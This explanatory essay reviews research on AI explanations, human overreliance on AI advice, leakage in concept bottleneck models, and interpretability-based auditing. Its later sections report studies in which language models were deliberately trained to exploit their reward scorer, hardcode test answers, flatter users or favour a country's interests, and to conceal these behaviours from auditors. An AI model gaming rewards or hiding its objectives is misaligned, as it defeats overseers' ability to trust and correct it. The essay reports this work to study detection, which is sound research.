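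In the first experiment, the researchers analyzed data from 147 participants and included probe questions with deliberately wrong advice. They split the participants in half by how often each accepted suboptimal advice, and called the upper half overreliers. A participant's answers to two probe questions predicted the correct half with 92 percent accuracy, and adding response times and personality traits did not improve the prediction. Easy puzzles made better probes than hard ones, presumably because many careful people also accept advice on a hard puzzle. The 92 percent figure may be somewhat inflated, because the overreliance rate they predicted appears to include answers to the probes themselves.

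In the second experiment, 526 participants answered two probes, which took about six minutes, and then received one of four kinds of assistance. Under the personalised policy, overreliers saw advice before answering when the AI was certain and got none when it was uncertain. Other participants saw advice before answering, except on easy puzzles where the AI was certain, when they had to answer once before seeing it. The other three kinds of assistance were the policy meant for the other group, advice always shown first, and a random mixture. The table shows participants' accuracy minus the AI's, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

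| Assistance | Overreliers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| The other group's policy | −0.03 | +0.08 |
| Advice always first | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| Random mixture | −0.10 | +0.09 |

Only the overreliers gained from personalised assistance. The differences among the other participants were not significant, and neither was the overall effect (p = 0.11). The assistance also slowed the other participants, who took 51 seconds per puzzle, compared with 44 when advice always came first.

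The overreliers' gain depends on the researchers' generous assumption that the AI is uncertain exactly when its recommendation is wrong. Under that assumption, the personalised policy never showed an overrelier an outright wrong answer after the probes, but a real model is sometimes wrong with high confidence. The policy also worked by withholding bad advice, not by helping people recognise it.

An exploratory analysis suggests that people can learn to recognise wrong advice. Among participants who were not overreliers, those who received the random mixture accepted wrong recommendations 18 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent under the personalised policy. Swaroop and colleagues think the mixture taught people to verify the advice, while the personalised policy led some to trust it and others to ignore it. The kind of help people get in the first few minutes may therefore affect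 how carefully they read later explanations.

### Anticipating the reader's mistake

Another possibility is that most explanations leave out what people want to know. They list reasons for the AI's choice, but not why it is better than the one the person was about to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop, Doshi-Velez and colleagues tested explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one they predicted the person would make.

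Participants picked the best of seven exercises for an invented person, such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates for her. The ordinary explanation listed all the ways pilates suits her. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

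The researchers predicted the likely human choice, Q, with a model they had fitted to lay people's answers. They then compared it with the AI's choice, P, using weights learned from an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement. For each consideration c, such as intensity or flexibility, they calculated

Δ_c = w_c · (g_c(x, P) − g_c(x, Q))

where g_c measures how well an exercise suits person x in that respect and w_c is the weight the expert gives it. A positive Δ_c favours the AI's choice and a negative one favours the human choice. The explanation leaves out every consideration for which Δ_c is zero, and a language model turns the rest into prose.

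The analysis covered 628 people, who did five cases alone, 14 in one of five conditions, and then five more alone. People learned more from contrastive explanations than from ordinary ones. After adjustment for initial performance, those who had seen contrastive explanations got 47 percent of the final cases right, compared with 39 percent for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32 percent for those who had never had any AI help. But overreliance, the rate at which people followed wrong advice, was 58 percent with both kinds of explanation.

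The study's design made it hard for participants to avoid following wrong advice. When the simulated AI was wrong, it recommended the mistake that the human model predicted was most likely, and the explanation compared this with the second most likely mistake. Both options were wrong, so even a careful reading of the comparison would not have revealed the right answer. Some participants would also have made the same mistake without any advice, so the 58 percent overstates how many people the AI misled. But it did mislead some people, as accuracy in the cases where it was wrong was 14 percent with AI help and 29 percent without it.

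In another condition, participants answered first and then saw their choice compared with the AI's. Overreliance was 59 percent, and these participants felt less competent than people who saw the comparison before answering. Better skills might still reduce overreliance in the long run, because someone who knows the task can catch errors more easily. Buçinca and colleagues measured learning only within a single session, so they could not test this.

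### When checking is cheap

Researchers outside her group have found conditions under which explanations do reduce overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking it.

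They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. In the explanation condition, it also highlighted its route, which went through a wall when the answer was wrong. The highlighted route reduced overreliance on mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Checking whether a route crosses a wall is much less work than solving a 50 by 50 maze. The researchers had expected a reduction on the 25 by 25 mazes too, so explanations may have to save a lot of effort before they reduce overreliance. In later studies, explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more, and so did a larger payment for correct answers.

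Two studies from 2026 also suggest the effect depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Cohen, Feng and colleagues, used visual puzzles in which people infer the missing panel of a pattern. In the first experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent after they saw the answer and was 49 percent after they saw the explanation, but their confidence increased only after the explanation. A second experiment with 100 people also found no significant benefit from explanations.

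The results were different for questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. With explanations written by ChatGPT-5, participants got 72.5 percent right, compared with 48.5 percent when they saw only the AI's answer. They also corrected 47.5 percent of the AI's errors, up from 27.5 percent, though even this best condition left more than half uncorrected. Cohen and colleagues had chosen a set of questions of which the AI got 60 percent right, so people with explanations did better than the AI alone. But each condition had only 20 people, and none worked without AI, so the experiment cannot establish that people and AI do better together than either does alone.

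Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims and let them open the documents behind each verdict. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed flawed. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use the explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. A fluent explanation can therefore make people less likely to read the documents they need to check it.

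These studies show that explanations can reduce overreliance, which Doshi-Velez does not deny. In the Boston University abstract, she says there is a path towards models that help people decide better, provided that developers think carefully about both assumptions. The maze studies show when the second assumption holds. People use an explanation to catch errors when it makes checking an answer much easier than working one out. A highlighted route does this because people can see whether it crosses a wall. A list of four facts from a patient's history probably does not, since the doctor must still work out whether those facts justify the drug, which is most of the original task.

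The clearest evidence in favour of explanations comes from a maze task, and it is hard to apply to the decisions Doshi-Velez cares about most. A maze is a completely specified problem, so a program could check the route for walls without involving anyone, and by her own argument this is where people need explanations least. Her case for interpretability concerns goals that nobody has managed to write down in full, where a doctor who needs to notice a missing consideration has no clearly defined error to look for.

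### Options instead of answers

Doshi-Velez has increasingly turned from explaining recommendations to changing how an AI presents them. On the reinforcement-learning podcast TalkRL, she described the problem as finding how an AI should provide information so that the human and the AI together make the best possible final decision.

In her 2024 interview with The Harvard Crimson, Doshi-Velez suggested presenting three or five options, each with its expected pros and cons. A model that can make one prediction can easily make several. She thinks choosing between options puts people in "a very different brain state" from being told what to do. Doctors who get a single instruction may follow it because the AI seems authoritative, or because they would have to justify themselves to their employer if they ignored it and something went wrong. Explaining the recommendation doesn't remove that second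 reason.

Her group has also built a prototype that lists a patient's conditions from the health record and lets the doctor switch each one on or off. In her example, a patient sleeps badly but has never been diagnosed with insomnia. The doctor can switch insomnia on to avoid drugs that would make the patient's sleep worse. "I don't think you can just tell people to behave," she said, and argued that the design itself has to invite engagement.

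The switches address missing information more directly than an explanation does, because a doctor who notices that a fact is missing can supply it immediately. But she can supply only the facts that the designers provided a switch for.

The evidence that showing doctors several options reduces overreliance is still weak. Clinicians in the antidepressant study saw numerical predictions for five drugs, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. But the list highlighted one drug as the recommendation, a feature Doshi-Velez wants to remove. Contrastive explanations, which set out the merits of two options but also marked one as the AI's suggestion, left overreliance unchanged. A fair test would give doctors several options, including some bad ones, without recommending any, and count how often they chose a bad one.

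### A conversation with the patient

In *How to reject mediocrity* (Boles, 2026), a Harvard Gazette interview published in November, Gajos said that he and Doshi-Velez had taken several years to realise that "we were solving the wrong problem" in the antidepressant project. They had worked on how to deploy her system in the doctor's office, including what explanations to provide, but the doctors had not become more accurate. As the team kept working with them, the doctors realised that the tool was distracting them from the patient. Patients needed to be more invested in their treatment, and this mattered more than a slightly more effective drug. Doctors made a difference by talking with patients and making sure they understood their options. Gajos concluded that technology should help doctor and patient discuss the most promising drugs, their side effects and the patient's preferences.

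This is a mismatched objective of the kind Doshi-Velez and Kim described in 2017, but here the researchers had chosen it themselves. They scored clinicians on picking the drug that experts preferred and did not measure whether the patient would commit to taking it. The simulated tool displayed a predicted risk that the patient would stop each drug, but a doctor could read that number without discussing it with the patient. No explanation of the model would have exposed the mistake, because the mistake was in the choice of task. The doctors found it by using the tool in their work. However, Gajos's account is a recollection, and the conversational approach needs its own trial.

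Gajos and Doshi-Velez have since co-founded the Center for Human-driven AI Research and Methods (CHARM) at Harvard, which they lead with Elena Glassman and Hanspeter Pfister. CHARM wants to judge a tool by whether it completed the task and whether "the person leave[s] stronger after using it." A summary for a negotiator, for example, is only one step in a negotiation.

One study on the centre's research agenda, by Buçinca, Gajos and Maja Malaya, takes personalisation further. According to Harvard's engineering school, their system decides case by case whether to show a full recommendation, a partial explanation or no answer, based on the person's estimated skill, how much they enjoy thinking hard, and the AI's confidence. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people who received assistance optimised for accuracy made better decisions than people who always received a recommendation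 with an explanation. In many cases, the person and the AI did better together than either did alone. The task was again to choose exercises for invented patients, so the experiments could not test whether real patients would want the exercises or keep doing them.

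## What do her arguments imply for mechanistic interpretability?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the internal computations that produce a neural network's behaviour, hoping to predict and control what a model does in situations nobody has tested. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace this effort to work in the 1980s on how networks represent concepts. By mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Features are patterns of internal activity that seem to stand for something. The typical reader of such findings is a researcher auditing a model for hidden faults. She understands neural networks, may have days for the audit, and can alter the model's internals and run it again. A doctor at the bedside, by contrast, has a few minutes with one patient and cannot access the model's internals.

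Doshi-Velez does not appear to have commented publicly on mechanistic interpretability, so this section infers the implications from her published arguments. Her closest remark, made with Glassman in 2024, is that language models are too big to interpret for global qualities. That would apply to a model's hidden objective, since it is a global quality.

### Scores that carry more than their names

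Her technical work closest to mechanistic interpretability is on concept bottleneck models. These models score a list of human-named concepts, then predict from those scores alone. For example, a model might turn motion sensor readings into a score for "increased tremors" and use that score to diagnose Parkinson's disease. If a doctor sees that a score is wrong, they can correct it, and the model updates its prediction.

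The scores are usually probabilities between 0 and 1, so they can carry other information. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model that tells cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so the concepts are useless for the task. But in training, the model can learn to score fur slightly above tail for cats and slightly below it for dogs. The numbers in this table are invented.

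| Image | "Fur" | "Tail" | Fur minus tail | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.99 | 0.97 | +0.02 | Cat |
| Dog | 0.97 | 0.99 | −0.02 | Dog |
| Same dog, after a person sets "fur" to 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | +0.01 | Cat |

In the last row, someone has told the model something true about the dog, and the prediction has become wrong. Researchers call this leakage. Havasi and colleagues found a severe case in photographs of 200 bird species. One model they trained named the species correctly 82.1 percent of the time but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1 percent of cases. Getting every concept right is a strict test, but a model they designed did so 81.4 percent of the time and named the species correctly 81.7 percent of the time. It used only yes-or-no concepts to name the species, and it predicted each concept in light of the earlier ones, so it could learn that fur and scales don't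 occur together.

Leakage can occur even when training does not reward it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark, Doshi-Velez and colleagues used images of handwritten digits from which they had removed every 4 and 5. They trained one network to score "is a 4" and "is a 5", then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using those two scores. The correct answer for both concepts was always no, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time. They explain that a score depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary for the concept, so it also carries some information about what the image looks like.

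Yes-or-no answers reduce the problem but may not remove it. In another experiment, the group used 100 random, meaningless concepts. A network could still tell odd from even with 92 percent accuracy using the scores and 78 percent accuracy using the yes-or-no answers.

This matters for mechanistic interpretability because auditors often interpret internal features by their labels. A sparse autoencoder, one of the field's main tools, rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. A language model then typically describes each feature in words. Unlike the concepts in a concept bottleneck model, these features were not trained to match their descriptions, so there is even less reason to trust their labels. A feature labelled "deception" may be active mostly on text about deception while the rest of the network uses its exact strength for something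 else. If an auditor switches the feature off and the behaviour changes, she has learned that the feature affects the behaviour, but not that deception is the reason.

Havasi and colleagues also proposed a way to measure what the names leave out:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Here I(y; c) is the amount of information the named concepts c give about the correct answer y, and I(y; c, x) is the amount the concepts and the raw input x give together. If C is 1, the concepts contain everything in the input that is relevant to y. If C is low, important concepts are missing. Their model sends the missing information through a separate, unnamed channel, which users can leave out of a prediction when they need a full explanation. Auditors who rely on labelled features could report a similar figure.

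Leakage has some uses. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if the scores predict much better than the yes-or-no answers, the concept list may be wrong for the task and experts should revise it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes that all leakage is harmful and that developers must eliminate it. An auditor can tolerate leakage if she knows about it and doesn't assume that a concept's label fully describes what its score encodes.

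### Explaining only the disputed decisions

The most ambitious aim of mechanistic interpretability is to reverse-engineer a whole network. In her medical work, Doshi-Velez has tried to reduce how much people need to understand. She told The Harvard Crimson that her group searched intensive-care records for similar patients whom doctors had treated differently, and found only about 15 types of situation in which doctors disagreed.

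Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) published a version of this analysis in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, using 15,653 intensive-care stays involving low blood pressure. In any hour a doctor could give fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure, both or neither. The software grouped similar patients and kept the groups in which more than ten patients had received each of at least two treatments. This reduced 102,844 points in time to 19 types of situation. The software recommends a treatment only in those situations and otherwise follows what doctors usually do.

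Doctors can check 19 recommendations one by one. In one group, patients had only slightly low blood pressure and most other measurements were unremarkable. Doctors tended to give them drugs anyway, but two of the three versions of the software advised no treatment, which Zhang and colleagues consider reasonable. Two versions also advised no treatment for the patients with the lowest blood pressure. The records probably showed little benefit from any treatment, since many of these patients were beyond saving. Software should not decide whether to stop treating such patients, and the short list lets a doctor review that advice. The abstract of a later paper from the same research group, by Esther Brown and colleagues, reports that the types of situation stay stable when researchers change the design of the analysis. AMIA, a medical informatics association, published the abstract.

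Auditors of language models can similarly narrow their search by looking only at what further training has changed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after such training. The agent identified what the training was about significantly better than agents that could only prompt the model.

A narrower search can miss faults, though. The intensive-care method cannot find a mistake that all doctors make, because it skips the cases on which they agree. Similarly, a model with a hidden objective may behave normally almost everywhere, so an auditor may have no disagreement to start from. Doshi-Velez's argument from incompleteness supports a wider search, since the fault may be one that nobody thought to list.

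### Proxies and real tasks

Much of the work on sparse autoencoders does not clearly meet Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that the evidence should match the claim. Researchers have commonly judged these autoencoders by how accurately their features reconstruct the network's original activity and how few features this takes, and both measures are proxies. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. Accurate reconstruction may not even show that the features are real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features.

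An experiment at Anthropic came much closer to application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do the real task. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. The auditors had no list of faults to check, and Doshi-Velez thinks this is when people need explanations. But they could combine several methods, so the result does not show how much looking inside the model contributed. The experiment also tested only one model, and its fault was planted.

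At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on a narrower task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a network's internal activity. In March 2025 the team announced that it was therefore giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The announcement covered only this line of research, although Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describe it as a retreat from mechanistic interpretability in general.

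The test was also unfavourable to interpretability. Training a probe requires prompts already labelled as harmful or harmless, so the criterion exists and a metric is enough. Sparse autoencoders should be most useful for finding things nobody has labelled. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) lists some promising results, such as removing bias from classifiers, but adds that each comes from a single example and that the comparisons with simpler methods vary in rigour.

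By December 2025 the DeepMind team had changed its approach more broadly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a "proxy task", a measurable stand-in for a real safety goal, and trying the simplest methods on it first. Such a task is closer to the simplified tasks in Doshi-Velez and Kim's middle level of evaluation than to a proxy like sparsity. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, where simply adding a pattern to the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods.

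The 2026 evidence comes from tests closer to open-ended auditing. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58 percent by having another AI write many varied openings for the model to continue, without looking inside the model. Tools that read or altered the internals helped somewhat with the easiest models but, on average, made results slightly worse with the models best trained to conceal their behaviour. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

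In some runs the tool supplied the right clue and the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder flagged features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The second assumption from Doshi-Velez's Boston University talk failed again here, with an AI in place of the doctor. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a better one might have followed the clue.

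A stronger reader did not help in the next experiment. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied mistakes and oddities that nobody had planted in the models. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 said that a function called with 10 and 2 would return values from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The familiar input names "max" and "min" had misled it, and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

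The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Doshi-Velez and her legal co-authors wanted explanations to answer the same kind of question. Opus's predictions were no better with any of three tools for reading the model's internal activity than with the transcript alone. One tool describes that activity in plain language. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered.

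Karvonen and colleagues think the same tools did well in earlier auditing games because a planted behaviour produces a detectable anomaly. If a model has been trained to conceal a secret word, an auditor can look for an active concept that does not appear in the conversation. With a natural mistake, the cause is one of many things already in the prompt. Their experiment covered only tools that read activity, so it does not rule out methods that trace connections through the network. Anyone with access to the model could try the edit directly, so the task is a stand-in for harder questions where there is nothing to check the tool's answer against, such as whether a model suspected a test without saying so.

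Defenders of these tools often say they are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which other methods can then test. That use would fit Doshi-Velez's argument, because the doctor with the cholesterol system needed something to prompt the question about adherence. In one published case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool pointed to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four such cases and found that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. But four cases are few, and someone had already noticed each behaviour, so they don't show what happens when the auditor doesn't yet know that anything is wrong.

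### Basic science and causal tests

The best reply to all these results is that a science can bring benefits long before anyone can measure them. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before inventing them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that when researchers must beat simple methods on a metric, the work that survives is whatever passed that test, whether or not it produced understanding. But Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him.

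Doshi-Velez's framework allows for basic science. She and Kim count scientific understanding among the reasons to want explanations, and they accept formal proxies while a method is immature. So a researcher who claims only to have found a mechanism does not need to run a user study.

She does need evidence for the mechanism, and the field has a test that most explanations for doctors lack. Suppose a researcher thinks a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third, and that a certain group of units holds the subtotal. She runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, then on 4, 5 and 6. She then repeats the first run but replaces that group's activity with its activity from the second. If she is right, the answer changes from 6 to 12, because the network now adds 3 to a subtotal of 9. Any other answer counts against her. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025)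 provides a general theory for such claims. The test is stricter than the 2017 legal paper's definition of a faithful explanation, which compares only predictions.

The remaining disagreement is about the word "intelligible". Geiger and colleagues describe the field's goal as intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify what a network does. Copying activity from one run to another tests whether an algorithm is faithful, but not whether an auditor understands it or would notice a fault in it. People can be slow to follow even rules they can inspect, as the alien recipes showed. By Doshi-Velez's standard, a claim that a circuit diagram helps people oversee a model must be tested with those people, or at least with the AI agents that now do some of their auditing.

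A mechanistic researcher could answer that nobody has to understand the diagram if it lets engineers correct the model. Engineers can test that claim about control by comparing the diagram with simpler ways of correcting the model, as the DeepMind team now recommends. The two sides may also differ on how long a young field can go without showing a practical benefit. Doshi-Velez and Kim set no deadline. The main question in Barez and colleagues' November 2026 survey of the field is still whether understanding how models work makes them safer.
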